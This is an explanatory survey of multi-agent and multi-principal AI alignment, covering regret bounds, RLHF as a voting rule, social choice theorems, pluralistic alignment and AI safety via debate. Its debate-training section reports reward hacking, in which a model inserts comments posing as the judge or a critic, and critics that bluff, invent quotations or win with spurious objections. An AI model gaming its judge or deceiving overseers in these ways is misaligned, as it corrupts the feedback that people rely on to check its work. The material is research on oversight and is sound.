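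- The calibration term, R, covers the loss from unequal weights. It can be set to zero if all the calibration ratios are equal or if all the agents have the same preferences.

If all three terms are zero, the principals get their best possible total. If any is above zero, a loss is possible but not certain.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that, in some games, even tiny mistakes by each agent can take the group from its ideal outcome almost to its worst. In many games such mistakes do much less harm, and the paper gives a tighter limit on the harm for those.

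The examples show how much the quality of the bound varies. These figures use K = 1 and totals instead of averages.

| Dock example | Alignment of each agent | Firms' loss | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal agents both rush | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Agents leave the dock empty | 0.58 | 6 | about 18 |
| Birch's agent multiplies its payoffs by ten | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |

The bound is exact for the pure failure of cooperation but useless for the misaligned agents, because the firms had only 6 points to lose. The misalignment term assumes the disagreement falls where it does the most damage, so it can greatly overstate the loss.

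Sourbut and colleagues also tested the bound on randomly generated games. In one set, with about ten outcomes per game, they varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9 and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the bound was looser in larger games and when the other measures were low.

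Another 100,000 simulated games were plotted to study calibration. Where the ratios were unequal, principals could lose welfare even though the agents were perfectly aligned and had no regret. The worst outcomes in these games came quite close to the bound. Since the theorem is already proved, the simulations mainly show how far typical losses fall below the bound. The payoffs were random, so the results don't show how often real agents fail.

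### What the model leaves out

Calculating the measures requires knowing everyone's payoffs for every outcome. When the measures were estimated from limited samples, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. An observer who only sees agents of fixed ability may never see the better or worse outcomes needed for comparison. The observer also has to watch the agents both alone and together, because their performance in one setting doesn't reveal their performance in the other. Even the alignment estimate assumed access to the agents' payoffs, which nobody can simply read off a language model.

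The model also pairs each principal with exactly one agent, so it doesn't cover Arden's three quarrelling agents or a single agent that allocates slots to every firm. Sourbut and colleagues list other pairings as future work, along with principals who act for themselves and games that unfold over time.

The assumption that principals don't act matters because principals might deliberately choose agents whose preferences differ from their own. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) studies players who jointly tell their representatives to pursue payoffs that differ from the players' own. Suppose Arden and Birch agree to make both agents value rushing two points less than the firms do. Like the dock owner's two-point fine, this makes both agents wait, and the firms get all 6 points. The change lowers individual alignment from 1 to 0.68 and reduces the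 firms' loss from 4 to 0.

This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit, in this case 8. A low alignment score is therefore not in itself evidence of harm. In the single-agent case, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a related distance also gives a lower limit on worst-case regret, so a large distance there means that a substantial loss is possible.

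The agreement between the firms is fragile too. If Arden secretly removed its agent's dislike of rushing, Arden would get 4 and Birch would get 0. The firms would then face the same dilemma in choosing their agents that the original agents faced at the dock.

A principal can also manipulate its agent by misdescribing what it wants. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) shows that the incentive to do this depends on how much better the agent would have done if its principal had given it a different report. This improvement can be smaller than the agent's full shortfall, because there may be good actions that no report would lead it to take. An agent can therefore play badly without giving its principal much reason to lie to it. In 60,000 random games, the possible improvement was strictly smaller than the full shortfall in 58% of cases.

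### Whose points count

All the regret figures for the dock weight a point for Arden and a point for Birch equally. Sourbut and colleagues make a similar choice by measuring welfare as the average payoff. They believe their concepts don't depend heavily on this choice, but the verdict on a particular case can.

Suppose Birch delivers medicine and each of its points should count four times. If both agents wait, the total is 3 + 12, or 15. If Arden waits while Birch rushes, the total is 0 + 16, or 16. The agents that always let Birch rush, which looked badly calibrated before, now score one point more than agents that both wait, which was perfect cooperation under the original scoring.

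Both firms do better if both agents wait than if both rush, so rushing is a failure of cooperation whatever weight each firm gets. The choice between Pareto-efficient outcomes does depend on the weights, because one firm's gain is another's loss, and the payoffs alone can't determine those weights. In the example with the cars, one passenger's payoffs vary three times as much as the other's. That passenger may care more about the route, or may just have used bigger numbers.

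Somebody therefore has to weigh the principals against each other before calculating their regret with the model, just as with the single agent that allocates slots to every firm.

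## What makes it hard for AI to serve many principals?

A single allocator for all the firms at the dock has no other agent to conflict with, but it has to serve several principals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explains why this is harder than serving one person. A robot with one principal shares that person's goal, so she gains by showing it what she wants as clearly as she can. When there are several principals, the robot pursues some combination of their goals, and any of them may gain by misleading it.

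The designers of a shared system have to decide whose preferences count, how the system learns them and how it combines them. They also have to account for people who misreport what they want.

### Who gets asked

A common way to teach a language model what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators pick the better answer from each pair they are shown. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

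*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers have recruited annotators through online work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. It suggests drawing a representative sample of everyone the system affects, using the methods of citizens' assemblies, or letting those people elect representatives. At the dock, an allocator that learns only from the firms will ignore the neighbours who hear trucks at five in the morning, even if it treats the firms fairly.

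*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions, using feedback from its customers. Most of the customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money. A representative sample might not fix this, because low-income students could be a minority there too, and because the problem also comes from how training combines people's answers.

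### Five firms and three plans

Suppose five firms use the dock and the allocator has to follow one plan for all of them. Plan A reserves the mornings for large trucks, plan B gives every firm the same number of slots, and plan C draws lots each day. Arden, Birch and a third firm run large trucks, and they prefer A to B and B to C. The other two firms run small vans, and they prefer B to C and C to A.

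Plan A wins under majority rule because three of the five firms prefer it to each of the other plans. The Borda count, another voting rule, gives a plan 2 points for each firm that ranks it first, 1 point for each that ranks it second and none for each that ranks it last.

| | Three firms with trucks | Two firms with vans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| **Plan B** | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
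| **Plan C** | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins under the Borda count. Majority rule depends only on how many firms prefer one plan to another, whereas the Borda count also rewards B for being no firm's last choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says that the Borda count tends to select compromises over options that divide people. Critics of the Borda count complain that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

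### The vote inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard way of training a reward model ranks options by Borda count when it pools feedback from people who disagree. The method assumes that every option has a single score u, and that annotators choose a over b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). Training finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Since the data don't record who made each choice, the method treats a disagreement between two firms as inconsistent choices by one firm.

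Suppose each of the five firms compares every pair of plans. Plan A wins 60% of its comparisons against both B and C, so its average is 60%. Plan B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. Plan C's average is 20%. These averages are the Borda totals divided by ten.

At the best fit, each plan's predicted average equals its actual average, so the plan with the highest average gets the highest score. The scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that a firm picked at random would choose B over A 58% of the time, although 60% of the firms prefer A.

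A small gap in scores can have a large effect on the trained model. In the usual formula, training multiplies the odds of choosing B over A by e^(β × gap), where β sets how strongly developers push the model towards high scores. If β is 10 and the gap is 0.3, a model that began by choosing A and B equally often will choose B roughly 20 times as often as A.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can score each option independently of the rest. Halpern and colleagues describe several departures from these ideal conditions, some of which would change the winner at the dock.

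Many developers, for instance, keep only the majority answer to each comparison when they prepare the training data. This routine step replaces one voting rule with another, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. The reward model then gives Plan A the top score because Plan A wins both of its contests.

Near-duplicates can also affect the result. If somebody adds a fourth plan that differs from A only in the colour of the booking screen, and every firm ranks it just below A, then A wins the Borda count as well. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, A gets 11 points and B gets 9. This matters for language models because they produce many rewordings of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to define "close".

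A real reward model also can't score answers independently, because the same parameters produce every score. Researchers have proved that, under this restriction, training can rank answer A below answer B even when every annotator prefers A, a result that no standard voting rule allows.

### How much people care

Rankings don't show how strongly the firms feel. The next table gives two sets of invented values, both of which fit the rankings above.

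| | Mild preference for A among truck firms | Strong preference for A among truck firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Each truck firm's values for A, B, C** | 10, 9, 0 | 10, 1, 0 |
| **Each van firm's values for A, B, C** | 0, 10, 9 | 8, 10, 9 |
| **Total for A** | 30 | 46 |
| **Total for B** | 47 | 23 |

If the firms want the highest total, they should choose B in the first case and A in the second. But if each firm always picks the plan it values more, both cases produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They conclude that developers shouldn't treat a reward model's scores as average benefit.

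The scores rank the options by their average values if disagreement affects every option in the same way, like random noise of equal size. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because the grants matter enormously to some students and hardly at all to others. Giving strong feelings more weight would help the first group, but the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

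Collecting more information from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, given some assumptions about its structure. How long a person takes to choose may also indicate how much she cares.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on every method of combining rankings. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and he set these conditions:

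- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and has no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets them all. There must be one person whose preferences the group always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

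The Borda count fails the last condition. B wins when plan C is on the ballot, but if the firms drop C, A beats B by three votes to two, even though no firm has changed its mind about A and B. Majority rule meets that condition but can produce cycles. In a 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and three established voting rules pick three different winners.

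AI designers who combine people's rankings have to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. Conitzer and colleagues write that avoiding dictators and vetoes requires weakening the last one. The theorem doesn't rule out one system serving many people acceptably, and it doesn't imply that all voting rules are equally bad. It also doesn't cover systems that can compare how much different people care, and it applies only if every combination of rankings is possible. If each firm wanted the dock to open as close as possible to its own ideal time, majority voting among an odd number of firms would produce no cycles.

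Another response to cycles is to let the system choose at random, with carefully set odds. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that Halpern and colleagues discuss, looks for a mix of answers that people prefer at least half the time to any other mix, instead of giving each answer a single score. For the 23 voters, it would choose B with probability 7/11, A with probability 3/11 and C with probability 1/11. For the five firms, it would always choose A, because A beats each of the other plans.

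Nash learning also has a better worst-case guarantee. Researchers measure this by distortion, the ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit a method achieves, under the least favourable values that fit the data. When annotators follow their own preferences closely, Nash learning has about the lowest worst-case distortion that any method can reach from one comparison per annotator. The distortion of standard reward learning can be at least twice as high. But the firms can't tell from this guarantee which column of the table they are in, and if they are in the first, A would be the wrong choice.

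### When it pays to misreport

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters report their rankings honestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that voters can have reason not to. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner without using chance, where at least three options can win and voters may have any ranking. Under any such rule, unless one voter is a dictator, some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

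The five firms are in such a situation under the Borda count. B wins by 7 points to 6 if every firm votes honestly. If Arden moves C above B on its ballot, B drops to 6 points and ties with A, so Arden gets its favourite plan if ties go to the earlier letter. If Birch also does this, A wins outright. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have the same incentive in RLHF, since RLHF follows the Borda count.

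The theorem proves that opportunities to manipulate exist, but not how common they are or whether people would use them. A paid annotator with no stake in the result has little reason to lie, and a voter who can't guess how others will vote may not know which lie would help. Conitzer and colleagues caution against relying on such ignorance to prevent manipulation. The firms at the dock have a lot at stake and can see each other's trucks, so they may have both a reason to lie and enough information to choose a lie that helps them.

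Some designs remove the incentive to lie by limiting what people can want or how they can express it. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the others give it a 6, so the average is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to her view. If the system uses the median, the result is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0. No one can gain by lying under the median rule as long as each person wants only to bring the final rating closer to her own. The theorem doesn't apply, because that assumption rules out many possible rankings.

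Fickinger and colleagues study the same incentive in people who show a robot what they want by doing a task themselves. In their multi-principal assistance games, a robot serves several people without knowing at first what each values. In one version, the people act first and the robot infers their values from what they do. It then acts to maximise some combination of those values, such as their sum.

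If people care much less about the demonstrations than about what the robot does afterwards, a version of Gibbard's theorem applies. If the designers also want each person to have one best way to behave, whatever the others do, and the robot doesn't use chance, they must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person choose. Fickinger and colleagues also tested a common inference method on a small grid with two simulated people. Honest behaviour was best for the second person when her values overlapped with the first person's. When the first person cared only about something worthless to her, a computer search found a misleading route that served her better. One toy example can't show how often people would benefit from misleading the robot, but the method has no built-in protection against it.

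Lying becomes less attractive when demonstrations have real consequences. Suppose each firm runs the dock for T turns, and the robot counts the plan each firm uses most often as that firm's vote. A firm values its favourite plan at 10 points a turn and the next best at 8. To hide its favourite, it has to use another plan in at least half its turns and lose at least 2 points each time, or at least T points in all. If the robot then runs the dock for one turn, the firm can gain at most 10 points, so it loses more than it gains by lying when T is above 10.

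Fickinger and colleagues prove a result that follows this logic, but its weakness is that the longer the robot will be used, the more practice is needed. If the robot ran the dock for 1,000 turns, a lie could be worth up to 10,000 points, and each firm would need more than 10,000 turns of practice to make lying unprofitable. The benefit is modest when practice and use last equally long. With three voters and three options, demonstrations removed the incentive to lie in only one ninth of all possible cases. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, describes another way around Gibbard's theorem. There too, people first reveal their preferences by working for their own benefit, and the robot then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs.

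### Choosing the voting rule openly

RLHF already contains a voting rule, but few developers chose it deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues propose that they do so, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. In the simplest version of their proposal, developers select and publish a voting rule, and several people rank the same answers. The rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. Everybody at the dock could then see whether the allocator used majority rule or the Borda count, and argue about that choice.

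A more elaborate version trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate any answer. Developers can then simulate a representative population and combine the predicted ratings, either during training or each time someone asks a question. This needs fewer annotators per answer, but it replaces people's views with predictions about people like them. If the predictions are least accurate for small groups, as seems likely where data are scarce, the simulated vote will misrepresent the groups it was meant to include.

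Conitzer and colleagues also consider giving each group its own AI system when groups disagree. They acknowledge that these systems may have to interact and could conflict, which would turn a multi-principal problem into multi-agent risk.

### Preserving disagreement

A system that talks to people doesn't always have to settle on one answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect different views:

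- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. Asked about the dock, it would explain the case for each plan.
- A steerable model can faithfully adopt a given perspective. On request, it would argue as a van firm would.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It would recommend A 60% of the time and B 40%.

Each kind requires someone to decide something its definition leaves open: which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may select, or which population the model should match. The kinds can also conflict, since a model that lists every reasonable answer doesn't reproduce how often people give each one. And they suit a chatbot better than an allocator. The allocator can describe three plans, but each morning it has to follow one. It could follow A on three days out of five and B on the other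 two, if the firms could accept the changes.

Sorensen and colleagues found signs that ordinary alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. They compared models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, before and after training, using a distance that is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. After training, Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter model moved from 0.37 to 0.53 away from American answers, and Gemma moved from 0.33 to 0.51 away from Japanese answers. For comparison, the American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart. The pattern held for nearly every model they tested, though these models are now old. Matching a population also isn't always desirable, since harmful views would appear as often as people hold them.

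Training can also preserve information about disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested them on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which standard each had used. The range widened where the two standards conflicted. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. The best of the new models did so in 13% when the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The disagreement came from giving annotators different instructions, so the test is only indirect evidence about people with different values.

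More recent methods try to build disagreement into the system. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method that trains a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split among annotators. For the five firms, one model might favour A and another B, weighted three to two. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train a single small model to give several defensible perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a base model, a set of models for different communities and another model to summarise their answers.

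However, it is hard to check whether a system has adopted somebody's values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested language models on decisions for organisations with different policies. In one type of decision, the models' final answers were about equally accurate, even though some models' reasoning followed the organisation's policy much better than others'. An organisation that checked only the answers could therefore pick a model that applied somebody else's priorities, and might not notice until a new kind of case came up.

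### Should AI combine preferences at all?

All these methods start from people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that satisfying combined preferences is the wrong aim.

The strongest theoretical case for that aim comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system follow the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty and all share the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Harsanyi proved that the system must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The proof doesn't fix the weights, but he argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person she would be would count everyone the same.

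Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject several of these premises. People may have no settled preference between very different goods, in which case no single utility number describes what they want. Comparing utilities between people requires a moral judgement that utility theory can't supply. Developers may also collect the wrong kind of preferences. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, without meaning that this would be right or lawful. And if most annotators don't notice a certain kind of insult, a system trained by counting every judgement equally will keep making it.

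Critics also have practical objections to building one AI that serves all of humanity. Working out and maximising everyone's preferences would take an enormous amount of computation, and developers who answer to investors and a government have no incentive to build a system that serves everyone impartially. Such a system would also concentrate a great deal of power. These objections are strongest against a single AI planner for the whole world, and an allocator for five firms could avoid most of them.

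Their alternative is contractualist, meaning it rests on standards people could agree to. Each AI system would follow standards suited to its role. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others. The firms at the dock wouldn't need a common scale of value. Each might agree, for its own reasons, that perishable goods go first and that no firm waits more than an hour. Preferences would still be useful as evidence of what people could accept.

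People may also disagree about standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that systems could follow the rules people would agree to if they negotiated, and that each party can use its own system where doing so hardly affects anyone else. They also expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. This last point is plausible, but the first two help less at the dock. Every slot one firm takes is a slot the others lose, so separate systems would bring back the original conflict. Predicting a hypothetical agreement also means deciding how much each firm would give up, which is close to the weighting problem the approach was meant to avoid.

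Halpern and colleagues point out that constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles, also requires people to combine their views. They have to do so to produce the list, and somebody has to decide what to do when two principles conflict. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the contractualist approach by having AI systems approximate an ideal agreement when time or computing power is short. It defines the goal of the agreement as mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare, so it still needs some form of aggregation.

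The agreement the five firms can reach also depends on the plan already in place. If the dock currently draws lots, as in plan C, every firm would gain from a move to B, but the van firms would veto a move to A, so only B can replace the lottery by consent. If the dock already follows plan A, the truck firms will refuse any change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a fair agreement may need a fair starting point, so the firms would first have to settle what happens if they fail to agree.

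## How do debate and similar methods use several AI systems?

The manager with the solvent drums has no conflicting wishes to reconcile, unlike the allocator for the five firms. She only needs to know whether the plan for moving the drums is safe. If she rewards an AI system whenever its plan looks good to her, the system may learn to write plans that look good but aren't.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI system that is rewarded for showing the human judge what is wrong with the first system's answer.

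### The rules of the game

In its simplest form, the game has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, who might be whichever system "said the most useful true thing".
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes both systems better at winning.

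Suppose the first system says the plan is safe and the second says it isn't. The second notes that the route passes the forklift chargers, which can throw sparks. The first replies that the chargers are off at night. The second then produces the timer settings, which show that charging starts at 11 p.m. The manager can read a timer, so she can settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the plan.

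A complete case for or against the plan would also cover the floor, the ventilation and the seals on the drums, but the debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues reason that if both systems choose their strongest points, that one line is evidence about all the others, much as an amateur can guess which of two professional Go players is stronger by watching a single game.

Debate depends on the central claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They tested this informally with a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. The players can say what they like, but each may reveal only one pixel. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar might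 call it a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. Lying turned out to be extremely difficult in this game. Irving and colleagues accept that the claim needs testing for each kind of question, and a photograph probably favours honest players more than a moral dispute would.

Rewarding an AI system for being convincing could train it to deceive. Debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding the system's opponent for exposing any deception. The reward has to be zero-sum because, if both systems could earn a reward for appearing honest together, they could back up each other's lies.

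### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues worked out which questions a judge could settle if both sides played perfectly. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With one AI system to propose solutions, it can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check. With two systems that debate for a polynomial number of turns, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

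For example, suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. She also has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

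The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the chosen procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach the limit. Human judges are also less reliable than an algorithm, because they tend to accept arguments for what they already believe and can lose track of a long exchange.

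*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that a judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate transcript to reach the right verdict. This result concerns an idealised judge, so it doesn't show that a person would read those few bits correctly.

### Six pixels of a digit

The first experiment, in 2018, used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognise digits from a handful of random pixels. Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them.

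| How often the judge was right | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar can change its story | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar must name its digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit gave by far the best results. The judge then compared only two digits at a time, which is easier, but Irving and colleagues partly offset this by counting an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies worked. In most successful lies, the liar claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

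The experiment involved no language or people. The players chose their moves by searching thousands of possible continuations, with full access to the judge. The experiment supports the central claim for a game in which nobody can forge the evidence.

### Human and model judges

Julian Michael describes the next stage of the research in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. To test debate, researchers needed questions that the debaters could answer and the judge couldn't, so they asked about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that only the debaters had read. Debaters could show the judge verified quotations. For comparison, researchers also tested consultancy, in which other judges heard from a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time with either method.

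Michael's team hired members of New York University's debating team to argue, and judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got the same result with language models as debaters. Their judges also became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, which the theory predicts.

Some of this success may come from debaters fetching evidence from the hidden story, and not from the judge getting better at checking arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Fetching evidence would help the manager less if she already has every document about the solvent but can't follow the chemistry.

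Elasky and colleagues tested that position with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. In the debate version, a critic first said whether it agreed with the answer, then argued its case. The researchers scored judges by averaging how well they identified right answers and how well they identified wrong ones. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. In one of those three, the gap was 7 points under a simpler prompt.

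Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which is useful because model judges seem prone to that error. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, the three best judges made 60–65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer.

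In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit of debate, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. These results support giving a judge a good critic more than holding long debates.

People may gain more from debate than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

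| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Several people, debate and weighted voting | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvement for single human judges is statistically significant, but 58% is still a poor basis for approving a solvent plan, since random guessing would score 50%. The consultancy group also started ten points higher than the debate group, which makes the two harder to compare. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise on those questions, from 51% to 58%, could easily be due to chance.

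The models had less room to improve because they already knew most of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4's drop was not quite statistically significant. Across more than 40 experiments with model judges, though, Carro and colleagues found no consistent gain, and panels of model judges did no better after deliberating or voting than before. This is a problem for developers, who want to use model judges because they can't afford a human judge for every training example.

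### Training a model by debate

In most of these experiments, debate helped a judge assess answers that a system had already learned to give. Irving and colleagues also aimed to train the system itself to give honest answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model using verdicts from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not given the correct answers. The usual danger of such training is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task.

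Without a critic, the model began to insert comments in its solutions written as if they came from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when researchers trained the model on the correct answers. The gain from adding a critic was small, but accuracy then held steady instead of falling. Kenton and colleagues consider that more important, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

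In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. A rebuttal by the solver then made the judge more reliable, which suggests that longer debates can help weak judges during training even if they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

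In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) also saw the solver's accuracy rise, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They also caution that mathematics has definite answers, and that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one in questions of value.

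### When an honest debater can't find the flaw

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge if the debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many parts, one of which must be wrong, without anyone being able to tell which. Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one range. To win, he has to choose such a range, but he can only guess. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it into ten again,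 and he has to guess again.

One solution, doubly-efficient debate, makes Alice write out her whole argument in a form that a human could check. This protects Bob, but it loses the advantage of examining only a small part of a long argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep that advantage by giving the debaters different jobs:

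1. Alice, the prover, states her answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into parts.
3. Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true.
4. Alice picks a part whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process on that part until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

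In each round, Alice gains if Bob's estimates are inconsistent in the direction she named, and Bob gains if she named the wrong direction. Bob no longer has to find the factor, because he can say that the number is almost certainly not prime and that each range has a one in ten chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably show that any of these estimates is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on average, Bob can stop a dishonest Alice from profiting without using vastly more computing power than she does, as long as she breaks each claim into only a few parts.

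This makes it harder for an honest Alice to defend a true argument, since Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of it. The proof therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε.

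In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. Suppose instead that the solvent plan is safe only if all 100 valves are shut. If each valve has a 1% chance of being open, and no two are ever open together, then one of them is always open, so ρ is 100. An honest Alice can count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4, as in the drug example, and one in a hundred million when ρ is 100, as in the valve example.

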